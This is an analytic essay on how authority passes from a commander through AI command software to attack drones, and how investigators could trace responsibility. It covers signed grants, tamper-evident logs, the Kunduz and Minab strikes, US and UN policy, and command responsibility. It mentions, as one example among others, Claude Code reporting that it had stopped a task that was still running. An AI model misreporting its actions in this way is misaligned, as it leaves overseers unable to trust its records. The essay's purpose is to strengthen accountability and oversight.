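Suppose C gave G2 the eastern half of the box, and G2 gave its drone D5 the eastern edge of that half. At 14:33 D5 destroys a vehicle. Investigators later survey the crater and find it 10.4 km east of the corner from which the formation measures. The commander's written order ends the box at 10 km, so D5 struck 400 metres outside it. Four simple explanations would each leave different records.

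| Explanation | Eastern edge in the root grant | Does the commander's signing record list that grant? | Position used by D5's check | Was "allow" the right answer to that input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad grant | 10.5 km | Yes | 10.4 km | Yes |
| Faulty check | 10.0 km | Yes | 10.4 km | No |
| Position error | 10.0 km | Yes | 9.9 km | Yes |
| Forged order | 10.5 km | No | 10.4 km | Yes |

In the case of the bad grant, somebody on the commander's staff typed 10.5 instead of 10.0, and C and G2 passed the mistake down. Every machine then worked as designed. Investigators can discover this only if the written order survives separately from the grant. If the wrong edge appears only in D5's own grant, then G2 signed too wide a grant and D5's check failed to compare it with the one above.

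If the check was faulty, the same version of the program should make the same mistake in the laboratory, and every other drone running it has the same fault. If the program refuses the attack in the laboratory, D5 was probably running different software from what its records show, or its hardware failed. If no decision is on record, that suggests something triggered the release without going through the check.

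A position error is harder to explain than to detect. If all of G2's drones were 500 metres off from take-off, someone probably gave them the wrong reference point. If the error began suddenly at 14:20, the enemy may have been sending false satellite signals. D5's position might also have been correct, and it might have released its munition at a target inside the box, only for the munition to fly 500 metres too far. That would leave similar records to a position error, and investigators could tell the two apart only from the flight track and the fragments.

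In the last row, an enemy has stolen the commander's key and signed a new root grant with a wider box. All the signatures are valid, and the only sign of forgery is that the commander's own records don't list the grant. But a commander who had signed it and regretted it could delete the entry and claim forgery. Security engineers use the term "non-repudiation" for records that make such a denial implausible. Bucci and Lu point out that their value as evidence also depends on how people generate, protect and keep the records. A signing device that numbers its signatures and can't reset the count would be a useful precaution.

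A forged order without a new grant would not explain the crater, because D5's check would still block anything beyond 10 km. It could only explain why D5 was looking for that vehicle.

### Speaking for someone and acting on their behalf

*A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows, Lampson and Plotkin, 1993) sets out a logic for tracing requests through several machines. Its basic statement is "A says s", where A is a person, a machine or a key, and s is a claim or a request. A "speaks for" B if, whenever A says something, B counts as saying it too. For example, D5's key speaks for D5, so a message signed with that key counts as D5's own.

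It would be a mistake to let D5 speak for G2. Every request by D5 would then count as a request by G2, and an investigator who worked only from the conclusions could no longer separate them. The calculus has another form for delegation, "D5 for G2", which keeps both names. It starts from quotation:

D5 | G2 says s   means   D5 says that G2 says s

This is only D5's claim, which could be false. "D5 for G2 says s" also requires that G2 delegated to D5. Abadi and colleagues represent this requirement with an imaginary delegation server that backs up the quotation only if the delegation exists. For the whole chain, the request to attack comes from D5 for G2 for C for the commander. An access rule can give this combination rights that D5 doesn't have alone.

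The calculus can also express trust. A "controls" s if A's saying s is enough for us to accept s. D5's enforcement point accepts the position that the navigation unit reports, so it assumes that the navigation unit controls statements about position. Written this way, the decision to release the weapon is a short proof, and each row in the table is a different problem with it. With the position error, the navigation unit should not have been trusted about position. With the forged order, the commander's key no longer spoke only for the commander. With the faulty check, the conclusion didn't follow from the premises. With the bad grant, the proof is valid, but one of its premises is a statement that the commander made and didn't mean.

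This handles permission precisely, and it can also record that the scout reported a tank. It doesn't show whether G1 would have attacked without that report, or who could have stopped the attack.

Web services keep a simpler record of who acted for whom. RFC 8693, the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, lets a token name the party whose authority it carries. A separate field can name the current actor, with each earlier actor nested inside the entry for the one that followed. D5's token would name the commander, then D5 as the actor, with G2 inside D5's entry and C inside G2's. An investigator can read the order of events from the nesting. But the names are only as reliable as the server that issued the token. The list of actors also doesn't show how much authority each machine held, and investigators would need that information to find the step where a grant became too wide.

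### Horton, a protocol for assigning responsibility

A capability may leave no trace of who used it. Miller, Donnelley and Karp tried to fix this in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (2007) with the Horton protocol, which lets programs pass capabilities to one another while every program keeps track of whom to hold responsible for each request.

Suppose G2 has access to the camera of a scout in G3's group, and wants to share that access with D5. Under Horton, G2 doesn't simply copy its own access:

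1. G2 tells the scout that it wants to introduce D5.
2. The scout creates a separate access path for D5 and seals it so that only D5 can open it.
3. G2 passes the sealed package on.
4. D5 opens it and sends its requests along the new path.

The scout records D5 as responsible for everything that arrives on that path, and G2 as having made the introduction. If D5 sends abusive requests, the scout can cut off D5 without cutting off G2, or it can trust G2's introductions less. Without the seal, G2 could use the path itself and D5 would get the blame.

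Horton also handles units that act for others in a reasonable way. If D5 secretly forwards requests from D9, the scout holds D5 responsible for them. The scout may never learn that D9 exists, but D5 chose to forward the requests, so investigators know to examine D5 next. The same idea would work for weapons. A launch vehicle could keep a separate path for each machine that is allowed to ask it to release a drone, labeled with the name of whoever introduced that machine.

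### Logs that reveal tampering

Investigators also need to know whether anyone has changed the records. In a hash-linked log, software computes a short number for every entry from the entry itself and the number before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is a hash function, so in practice nobody can find two inputs that give the same result. If someone alters entry 41, h₄₁ and every number after it change.

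The links alone don't stop a person who controls the whole log from altering entry 41 and recomputing everything after it. Some of the numbers therefore have to be kept where that person can't change them. Suppose D5 sends its latest number, which is only 32 bytes, to G2 and two other drones every ten seconds. Anyone who later rewrites an old entry will produce numbers that don't match those copies. The receivers should also compare copies with each other, since a compromised drone could keep two logs and send some machines numbers from one and some from the other.

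*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a log for a machine that an attacker might later take over. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with a hash of it and erases the old one. Because nobody can reverse the hash, an enemy who captures D5 at 14:40 finds only the key for 14:40 and can't forge an entry for 14:33. Headquarters has a copy of the first key, so it can recompute the later ones and check every entry. The enemy can still delete old entries or add false ones from 14:40 onwards.

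None of this ensures that an entry is accurate. If D5's navigation unit reports 9.9 km when the drone is at 10.4 km, the log will preserve the wrong figure.

### Destroyed drones and missing entries

A one-way attack drone destroys its own log when it detonates. D5 therefore has to send its last records, which investigators will want most, to another machine beforehand. A decision record might be a few hundred bytes, which even a poor radio link can carry. Video is far larger, so G2 may receive proof that D5 used a certain image but not the image itself. Sending a small still picture of the target would be a good compromise.

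Jamming can prevent a drone from sending its record to a peer before it attacks. The commander could require the peer to confirm receipt before each attack, but then jamming would also stop the drones from attacking. For most missions it seems better to send the record without waiting for a reply and to store a second copy on a memory chip built to survive the explosion, like the chip in an aircraft's flight recorder.

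Hash links also reveal missing entries. Suppose D5's log contains entries 41 and 43, and G2 holds a copy of h₄₃. Since D5 needed h₄₂ to compute h₄₃, entry 42 must have existed. Its contents may be unrecoverable, and the gap doesn't show whether somebody deleted the entry, a memory chip failed or the explosion damaged it. If the commander's rules treated every gap as proof of guilt, an enemy could discredit a unit by damaging its memory.

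Copies of D5's messages on other machines prove what it sent and roughly when, but five copies of its reported position are no better evidence of where it was than one. A radar track or footage from another drone's camera would be separate evidence of its position.

The system under investigation also writes most of the evidence. C might record that it ordered D5 to stop when it had only planned to, just as Claude Code reported stopping a task that was still running in the test by Li and colleagues. A small recorder wired to the release mechanism would be safer. It logs each time current flows, and no AI model can write to it. Investigators can then match its entries against the enforcement decisions. A release with no matching decision means that something bypassed the check or that the record of the decision is missing. The recorder should preferably come from a different supplier, because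 a manufacturer may not want to find a fault in its own drone.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

A register outside the formation could keep part of the evidence safe. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues propose such a register as part of their Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Their proposal covers AI agents of all kinds and includes a chapter on defence.

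Under their design, a defence organisation registers each autonomous system before use, and a linked document names the officer accountable for it. The commanding system has its own entry. Each drone or software agent it passes authority to gets a child entry under that one, with limits on its permissions that get stricter at every step. The child entry stays in the register after the drone no longer exists, so investigators can still trace the drone's actions back to the commander. In the example, the register would still link C, G2 and D5 even if the enemy destroyed all three.

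Each machine has an enforcement point that applies the mission's rules. For every decision, the system records the version of the rules, the result and a digest of the input. It also records a named officer for each approval and each case that the machine referred upwards. Blycha and colleagues conclude that an inquiry could establish who authorized each engagement, under which instrument and on what data.

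That would document permission well, but it would provide less evidence than it seems to about the information the drone used. A digest can confirm that a saved image is the one the drone used, but it can't recreate an image that nobody saved. Blycha and colleagues allow for fuller "black box" recording where the mission's rules require it.

Loss of contact is a bigger problem. In the paper's worked example, a fictional rescue drone in the mountains checks its own manoeuvres while out of contact and returns the records when the link comes back. A one-way attack drone that loses contact will never return its records. The register would then show what D5 was allowed to do but not what it did. If G2 writes a new grant during jamming, the register can't receive the child entry until contact returns, and never will if the enemy destroys G2 first.

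The architecture is a design with no field results. Blycha and colleagues leave its use in lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list empirical validation among their open questions.

### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The case shows what an inquiry can find out when people made all the decisions. General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, summarised the findings that November, and US Central Command published a redacted report in April 2016. The investigators had interviewed more than 65 people.

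Afghan forces had asked for air support against a building they believed insurgents held, about 400 metres from the hospital. An American special forces commander on the ground, who could see neither building, approved the strike. The aircrew had taken off early without the usual briefing or the list of sites they must not attack, and an equipment failure then cut off their electronic messages. After they moved away to avoid what they thought was a missile, the coordinates they had received seemed to point to an open field, so they looked for a large building nearby that matched the verbal description and settled on the hospital.

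The crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram one minute before opening fire at 2:08 a.m. Headquarters had a list of protected sites that included the hospital, but nobody there noticed the match. Médecins Sans Frontières reached an officer at Bagram by telephone at 2:20, but headquarters and the ground commander did not realise what had happened until 2:37, after the crew had stopped firing.

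The inquiry could therefore answer all four questions. The ground commander had permitted an attack on a different building, and nobody had permitted one on the hospital. The aircrew chose the hospital from a verbal description that fitted both buildings. Headquarters could have stopped them with information it already had. The inquiry also found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges.

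Its main weakness was a lack of independence, since the US military was investigating itself. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an international fact-finding commission, but the commission never began work. The published report also left out most names, so the public knows what the people in each role did but not who most of them were.

The investigators could ask the aircrew what they had been looking for and why they chose that building. If D5 had made the same mistake, the investigators would have had to rely on records to find out that it had given a description more weight than its coordinates, and those records would exist only if somebody had designed the system to keep both.

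### The school in Minab, 2026

Much less is public about the strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, and reports that the Pentagon still had not released its findings by 26 November. The available information about who authorized the strike comes from leaks, letters from senators and outside investigators.

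The type of weapon is the clearest fact about the attack. Just Security identifies it as a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use them. The number of missiles is uncertain. Associated Press (2026) listed it as an open question in July, and a UN fact-finding mission later counted two, but Just Security describes a third strike.

Unlike in Kunduz, someone had apparently authorized an attack on the specific building that was hit. A person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post (2026) that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. The public doesn't know who approved it or when.

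The choice of target involved software. O'Connor reports that the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform for intelligence and command, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many officers can review targets at the same time. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg's sources said that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack that day, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision, but this was his own assessment and not a finding. If he is right, Maven only recommended the target, and a chain of grants would not show its role.

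The information was old. American records still listed the site as part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base, to which it had once belonged. Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that an analyst had reportedly questioned the assessment as early as 2019, yet the military kept revalidating the school as a target. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) in March that they did not yet know who had failed to verify the data, and officials have not publicly answered that question since.

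Several people could probably have stopped the strike. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date, and that two sources gave "expediency" as the reason. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the warnings appeared in the platform staff use to develop targets. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. These accounts rest mostly on anonymous sources, but they agree that the military had reason to doubt the target before it fired.

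The inquiry itself has become hard to examine. Cohen reports that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April. Central Command, which directed the war, has held it since, according to Cohen, and has let only a handful of officers see the interviews. As of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One American official said the inquiry was meant to replace that review and attributed the delay to failures going back years. When Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, asked the Pentagon about a letter from more than two dozen senators, an official said only that the investigation was continuing.

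The military may well know the answers to all four questions, but better logs would not make it publish them. A hash-linked record can show that nobody has altered the evidence, but it doesn't give outsiders access to it. A legislature could require that an outside body receive a copy of each record as soon as the system creates it, under seal if necessary, before anyone knows whether the strike will be controversial.

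The case also shows that checking where data came from is not enough, because a signed entry from the official target database would pass however old it was. For fixed targets, a grant could state the maximum age of the information behind an attack, say 30 days, and the enforcement point could refuse anything older unless a named officer signed an override. If the reports are right, the entry for the school would have failed that test years before the war. The commanders could still have overridden the refusal, but investigators would have had their names the same day.

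## Who may re-delegate, and who answers for the result

An officer who signs an override is easy to identify afterwards, but it is harder to say who answers for an attack when C gave authority to G1, G1 gave it to D1, and no person looked at the target. Armies and courts have long had rules for people who pass on authority, and most arguments about machines draw on those rules.

### What a human delegate may pass on

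The US Army's command policy, Army Regulation 600-20, lets commanders assign parts of their authority to subordinates, but the commanders keep overall responsibility for whatever their command does or fails to do. Each subordinate also becomes responsible for a share. Delegation between people therefore increases the number of people who answer for the result, but delegation to C does not.

Commanders can't delegate all of their authority. Under American joint doctrine, the head of a combatant command, such as the one for the Middle East, must keep overall authority but may delegate the narrower authority to direct operations. Under the doctrine on air defence, the joint force commander holds engagement authority and may delegate it to a subordinate commander. The level of approval required can also depend on the stakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Human Rights Watch, the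 defence secretary had to approve any strike that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians. A root grant could similarly set a separate limit on re-delegations for each kind of target, such as two for tanks in open country and none for anything near a village.

Under an old legal maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate cannot delegate. The English Court of Appeal explained it in *De Bussche v Alt* (1878). A shipowner had hired a firm to sell a ship in East Asia, and the firm, with his agreement, appointed Alt to sell it in Japan. Alt bought the ship himself and resold it at a large profit. The court held that an agent normally can't hand the job to somebody else without the owner's permission, because the owner trusted that particular agent. Since this owner had agreed, Alt owed his duties directly to him and had to give up the profit.

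The maxim is therefore a default, not a ban. If a root grant doesn't mention re-delegation, an enforcement point should treat the silence as a refusal. But the shipowner could also sue Alt, whereas a commander can't sue or discipline D1.

Under the *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the case law, an agent needs the principal's agreement to delegate tasks that require discretion but can delegate mechanical tasks more easily. Much of the disagreement about AI commanders is over which of their tasks require discretion.

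### If C may only assign tasks

One position is that C may assign tasks but not delegate authority. The human commander would grant authority directly to every armed drone, and C would decide which drone goes where. The defence officials who told Bloomberg that generative AI should translate commands, not control drones, come close to this view. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) also fits it, because it defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", which on an ordinary reading excludes machines.

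In the example mission, the commander would sign six grants of one engagement each, and six of the twelve armed drones would fly without authority to attack. If the enemy shot down two of the authorized drones before they attacked, the formation could make only four attacks until the commander signed new grants.

This position settles less than it seems to, because the grants still cover any armoured vehicle in a 10 km box and C, G1 or D1 has to pick the vehicle. D1 still attacks the farmer's tractor when the scout reports it at 14:28; the only difference is that the commander personally signed D1's grant. C still has a great deal of authority in the security sense, even though it has no engagement authority in the military sense.

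### If C may re-delegate within express limits

The example mission is based on another position, that C may pass on authority if the root grant expressly allows it and sets the limits. Engineers who design permissions for software agents mostly assume this. Blycha and colleagues apply it to defence with a register that places each drone's entry under the commanding system's.

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher who works on military autonomy, proposes a way for a human to authorize such actions responsibly in advance. She bases it on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would accept if they later become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", a commander would deliberate before the mission and record what the machines may do in situations too fast, or too slow, for a person to follow. The commander's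 responsibility would then rest on a decision made with time to think.

A directive on re-delegation would have to state what authority C may pass on, to which machines and through how many levels, and what authority lapses if C is lost. It should also state what evidence an attack requires. If the commander allowed D1 to attack on one scout's report without a second sensor, that choice contributed to the farmer's death, and investigators can ask whether it was reasonable.

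The medical comparison also points to a weakness. Patients can't foresee every illness, so doctors and relatives have to interpret their written instructions. In the mission, software would interpret the commander's instructions, and it might not recognise when it faces a situation the commander hadn't considered, such as a tank crew trying to surrender.

### If a person must choose each target

The strictest position is that machines should have no discretion over the use of lethal force. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called for a ban on machines with the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement. The Stop Killer Robots campaign wants binding rules that keep people in control. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit only autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict well enough, and to restrict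 the rest. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

C could still be useful under this position. An operator could pick a tank and sign an order for that tank alone, and C and G1 could relay the order to D1 with no discretion to change it. If jamming cut the link to the operator, the drones could finish attacks on targets the operator had already chosen but couldn't attack new ones.

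Discretion is hard to define precisely. A heat-seeking missile may lock onto an aircraft that the pilot who fired it never saw, and a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. Supporters can reply that these weapons follow a fixed, simple rule, whereas C weighs many possible targets in ways its commander can't predict. They can also point out that most countries have banned anti-personnel mines.

A human can also make the choice without exercising real judgment. A person apparently approved the building in Minab as a target, and the operator in the tractor case may see only the scout's picture.

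| Question | C only assigns tasks | C may re-delegate within limits | A person chooses each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs D1's authority? | The commander | G1, under the grants from the commander and C | The commander or an operator, for one target |
| Who picks the tank? | C, G1 or D1 | C, G1 or D1 | A person |
| What happens when the scout reports the tractor? | D1 attacks | D1 attacks | The operator decides |
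| What can the formation do if jamming cuts off headquarters? | Drones with grants can attack | Group leaders can also authorize other drones | The drones can finish only attacks already ordered |

For tanks in open country, explicit limits on re-delegation seem better than a ban, since C picks the targets either way and the limits at least make the arrangement visible. The case for having a person choose the targets is much stronger near houses, provided that person has time to decide and some information that didn't come from the scout.

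### Directive 3000.09 and the overdue update

The main American rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service says that American policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports, and that human judgment means involvement in how, when, where and why a weapon is used, not manual control.

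The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a general class of targets does not. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets once somebody has activated it.

D1 is therefore an autonomous weapon if its grant covers any tank in a 2 km square. Having C choose the tank wouldn't make D1 semi-autonomous, because C is a machine and the directive defines an operator as a person.

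Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions mainly cover defence, such as shooting down missiles aimed at a base, and none covers a hunt for tanks. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, but the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review. According to the Congressional Research Service, changes caused by machine learning also require new testing. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the Swarm Forge request for drones that learn during a mission.

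Parts of the directive resemble an envelope, because they require a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. But the directive has no rule on whether one machine may pass authority to another, how many times, or with what record. It also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapon systems, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover C if C runs on a computer in an unarmed vehicle.

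NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline passed on 3 September, and no update was public by early December. The memo that Vincent obtained doesn't list an update among the milestones for the Autonomous Warfare Command either. Congress may learn of a change before the public does, since the defence secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

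The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule is useful for re-delegation because a manufacturer that could change C's software during a mission would have authority over every drone below C, even though no grant of authority named the manufacturer.

### The UN weapons talks

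Countries discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members adopted eleven guiding principles. One requires humans to remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for autonomous weapons to operate within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

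Neither principle clearly forbids re-delegation. A government could argue that a mission with a human commander at the top satisfies both, even if the machines re-delegate authority among themselves, while an opponent could say that a chain with C and G1 in the middle is no longer a human chain. The principles aren't binding, so a court is unlikely to settle the question.

A more detailed 2025 draft from a CCW expert group described an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. This wording suits a formation better than the American definition because it could cover C and its drones together. The draft also called for human judgement and control suited to the context, with limits on targets, duration, area and scale, much like the fields of an envelope.

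The report the group adopted in September 2026 was weaker. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it "heavily watered-down". At the CCW's review conference in Geneva that November, most states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the CCW decides by consensus. According to Løvold, who favours a treaty, American and Russian objections weakened the text over several days. By about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

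CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise reports that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be binding. States that want firmer rules can pursue a treaty outside these talks, but it would bind only the countries that join it. For now, commanders who let machines re-delegate must rely on the general law of armed conflict and their own countries' policies.

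### Australia's accountable officer

Australia's defence department published an AI policy in March 2026 that puts more weight on naming an accountable person. Defence Connect's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* reports that each AI capability will have a defined "accountable officer" and that the policy applies from research to decommissioning. On its *Artificial intelligence* page, the department promises to preserve individual accountability for decisions that AI supports.

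In the example mission, an officer would be accountable for C before anyone launched a drone. But that officer might be responsible for C only as a piece of equipment, while a different officer signs the root grant. If C passed authority to a drone whose recognition software nobody had tested in farmland, each officer could blame the other. The policy would handle re-delegation better if one of them also had to approve the list of machines to which C may pass authority.

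An article in The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, argues that the policy sets out principles but not the standard a commander must meet in practice. It describes a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike that a partner country's model recommends with a confidence of 0.94. The commander must ask the legal officer whose standard applies. The United States requires appropriate levels of human judgment, Britain requires appropriate human oversight, and NATO's principles call for clear human responsibility.

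The article proposes a spoken check. The operator reads out the recommendation, the model's name, its confidence and the origin of its data, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorizing the strike. This could work for six tanks in an hour, but not for grants that G1 signs in flight. For those, the commander would have to settle the same points before launch.

Re-delegation makes the coalition problem worse. If an American C passed authority to an Australian G2, the Australian drones might attack based on an American judgement of what is appropriate. A national enforcement point on each drone, with limits that only an Australian officer can change, would at least keep the drones within those Australian rules that a machine can check.

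### Whether the commanding software is itself a weapon

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the updated directive treat commanding software as an autonomous weapon system. It argues that the existing definition already defines these weapons by their function, selecting and engaging targets, but that people still apply it to the drone or munition. If C chooses the targets and directs the drones, C does what the definition describes. Under the proposal, an autonomous weapon would be any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated.

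This would close the loophole for a C that runs in an unarmed vehicle. C and any major changes to its algorithms would need senior approval. But CSIS also writes that the directive would then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include the unarmed scout, whose report led to the attack on the tractor. It would also include weather forecasting programs, which can contribute to a kill, and reviewing all such software would overwhelm the officials. The narrower wording, which requires both selection and engagement, is more practical.

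Even under the narrower wording, the officials could review C and D1 separately, and each might pass. Many of the problems in earlier sections came from how machines work together, so the officials would need to review the formation and its rules for passing authority as one system.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends that the Pentagon clarify its existing categories, starting with the specific target group. In its example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may now search for them one by one, and whether the commander who approved the original target would answer for an unlawful attack.

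The same thing could happen to a grant. If the commander authorized an attack on "the column on the river road" and C divided the column among three groups, each drone might look for any tank that could have belonged to the column. Ending the grant when the column breaks up, or a few minutes after a person last saw it, would be a small change with a large effect on who actually selects the target.

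The two proposals are closer than their titles suggest, because the Just Security article also says the Pentagon should decide where AI agents that plan operations belong. The article also gives a good reason to look beyond definitions. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator reportedly has to approve each engagement. A machine's technical abilities therefore don't determine what it is authorized to do. Neither proposal would settle whether C may pass its authority on.

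### Command responsibility

Under international law, commanders can be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes superiors responsible if they knew that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, or had information from which they should have concluded this, and didn't take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or punish it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires effective command and control over the forces, and covers commanders who should have known of the crimes. The United States has ratified neither treaty, but its military law accepts the principle.

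Command responsibility requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and D1 can't commit one. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual holds that the law of war binds people, not weapons. If no human below the commander committed a crime, command responsibility in the strict sense does not apply. Some scholars would extend it to machines by analogy, but the commander's duty to punish subordinates would make little sense for a drone.

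A commander may still be directly responsible. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. A commander who knew that the recognition software confused tractors with tanks, and used it over farmland anyway, could be guilty of launching an indiscriminate attack. A commander who had good reason to trust the software probably would not be.

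A long chain of machines makes it harder to establish what the commander knew. Suppose the scout has already misidentified two vehicles, and the warning has to pass from the scout to G1, then to C, then to the commander. If each step independently passes on 90 percent of warnings, the commander receives about 73 percent. But appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the *Čelebići* case that the information only has to be available to the superior, who need not have read it. A warning in a log that the commander could open might therefore count. The judges also held that neglecting to look for information is not enough by itself under that tribunal's law. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is stricter on commanders.

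Control also weakens with distance. The *Čelebići* judges defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. A commander whose cancellation can't reach D1 can do neither until D1's grant expires. In 2018 the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, on appeal, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on what he could do from another country. A commander of jammed drones might try a similar defence. The obvious answer is that the commander chose the length of the grants and the number of re-delegations before launch, while still in full control.

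### State responsibility

A state's responsibility for its armed forces depends much less on the length of the chain of delegation. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which courts widely treat as a guide to customary law, the conduct of a state organ counts as the state's own even when the organ exceeds its authority. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. A drone is equipment that those forces chose to use, so the number of machines between the commander and the explosion shouldn't affect the state's responsibility.

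The state must also have broken a rule. If its forces took all feasible precautions and still mistook the tractor for a tank, the attack may have been tragic but lawful. A long chain matters here because each additional machine is another thing the state could have tested, limited or supervised.

Responsibility is harder to divide in a coalition. If one state owns C and another owns D5, both may have contributed to a wrongful attack, and each can argue that the other's machine made the mistake. Under the 2001 articles, more than one state can be responsible for the same wrongful act. A state that aids another's wrongful act is responsible only if it knew the circumstances, which may be hard to prove when software provided the aid.

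State responsibility also leads mainly to claims between governments, and families seldom receive much. After Kunduz, the US military made condolence payments of $6,000 for each person killed, without accepting legal liability.

### The alleged responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can predict their behaviour well enough to deserve blame for it. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer for a truly autonomous choice, and meaningless to blame the machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because he thinks a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death.

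One reply is that commanders are responsible for the risk they chose to take, even if they couldn't predict the particular result. A commander who fires artillery, for example, doesn't know where every fragment will land. This argument works well for the root grant because, if the enforcement points work, the commander can know the area, the time window and the maximum number of attacks. It works less well for D1's choice of which vehicle to attack, or for anything the machines do jointly that the envelope doesn't limit.

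Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare autonomous weapons with bridges in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). Society accepts some risk that a bridge will collapse if its engineers met a reasonable standard, and if it collapses anyway, there may be nobody to blame. On this view, a death for which nobody is to blame isn't always an injustice, but somebody must answer for setting the standard and for meeting it. For C, that would include a standard for how often authority may reach the wrong machine or the wrong target. No military has published such a standard.

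The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof gives a different answer in *War Torts* (2016), proposing that states should pay for serious injuries their autonomous weapons cause, without anyone having to prove criminal intent. The farmer's family could then receive compensation while investigators were still working out whether the scout, G1 or D1 made the decisive mistake.

These replies weaken Sparrow's argument considerably, but a long chain of delegation makes one version of it more serious. Many people contributed to the attack on the tractor. An engineer trained the recognition software, another officer approved the table of vehicle types, someone gave the scout the right to nominate targets, and the commander allowed two re-delegations. Each may have acted reasonably without knowing what the others assumed. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it existed long before AI.

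An advance directive could reduce the problem by naming an officer responsible for each of these decisions before the mission. The officer who allowed attacks based on a single scout's report would have to sign for that choice, and would have a reason to ask the engineer how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank.
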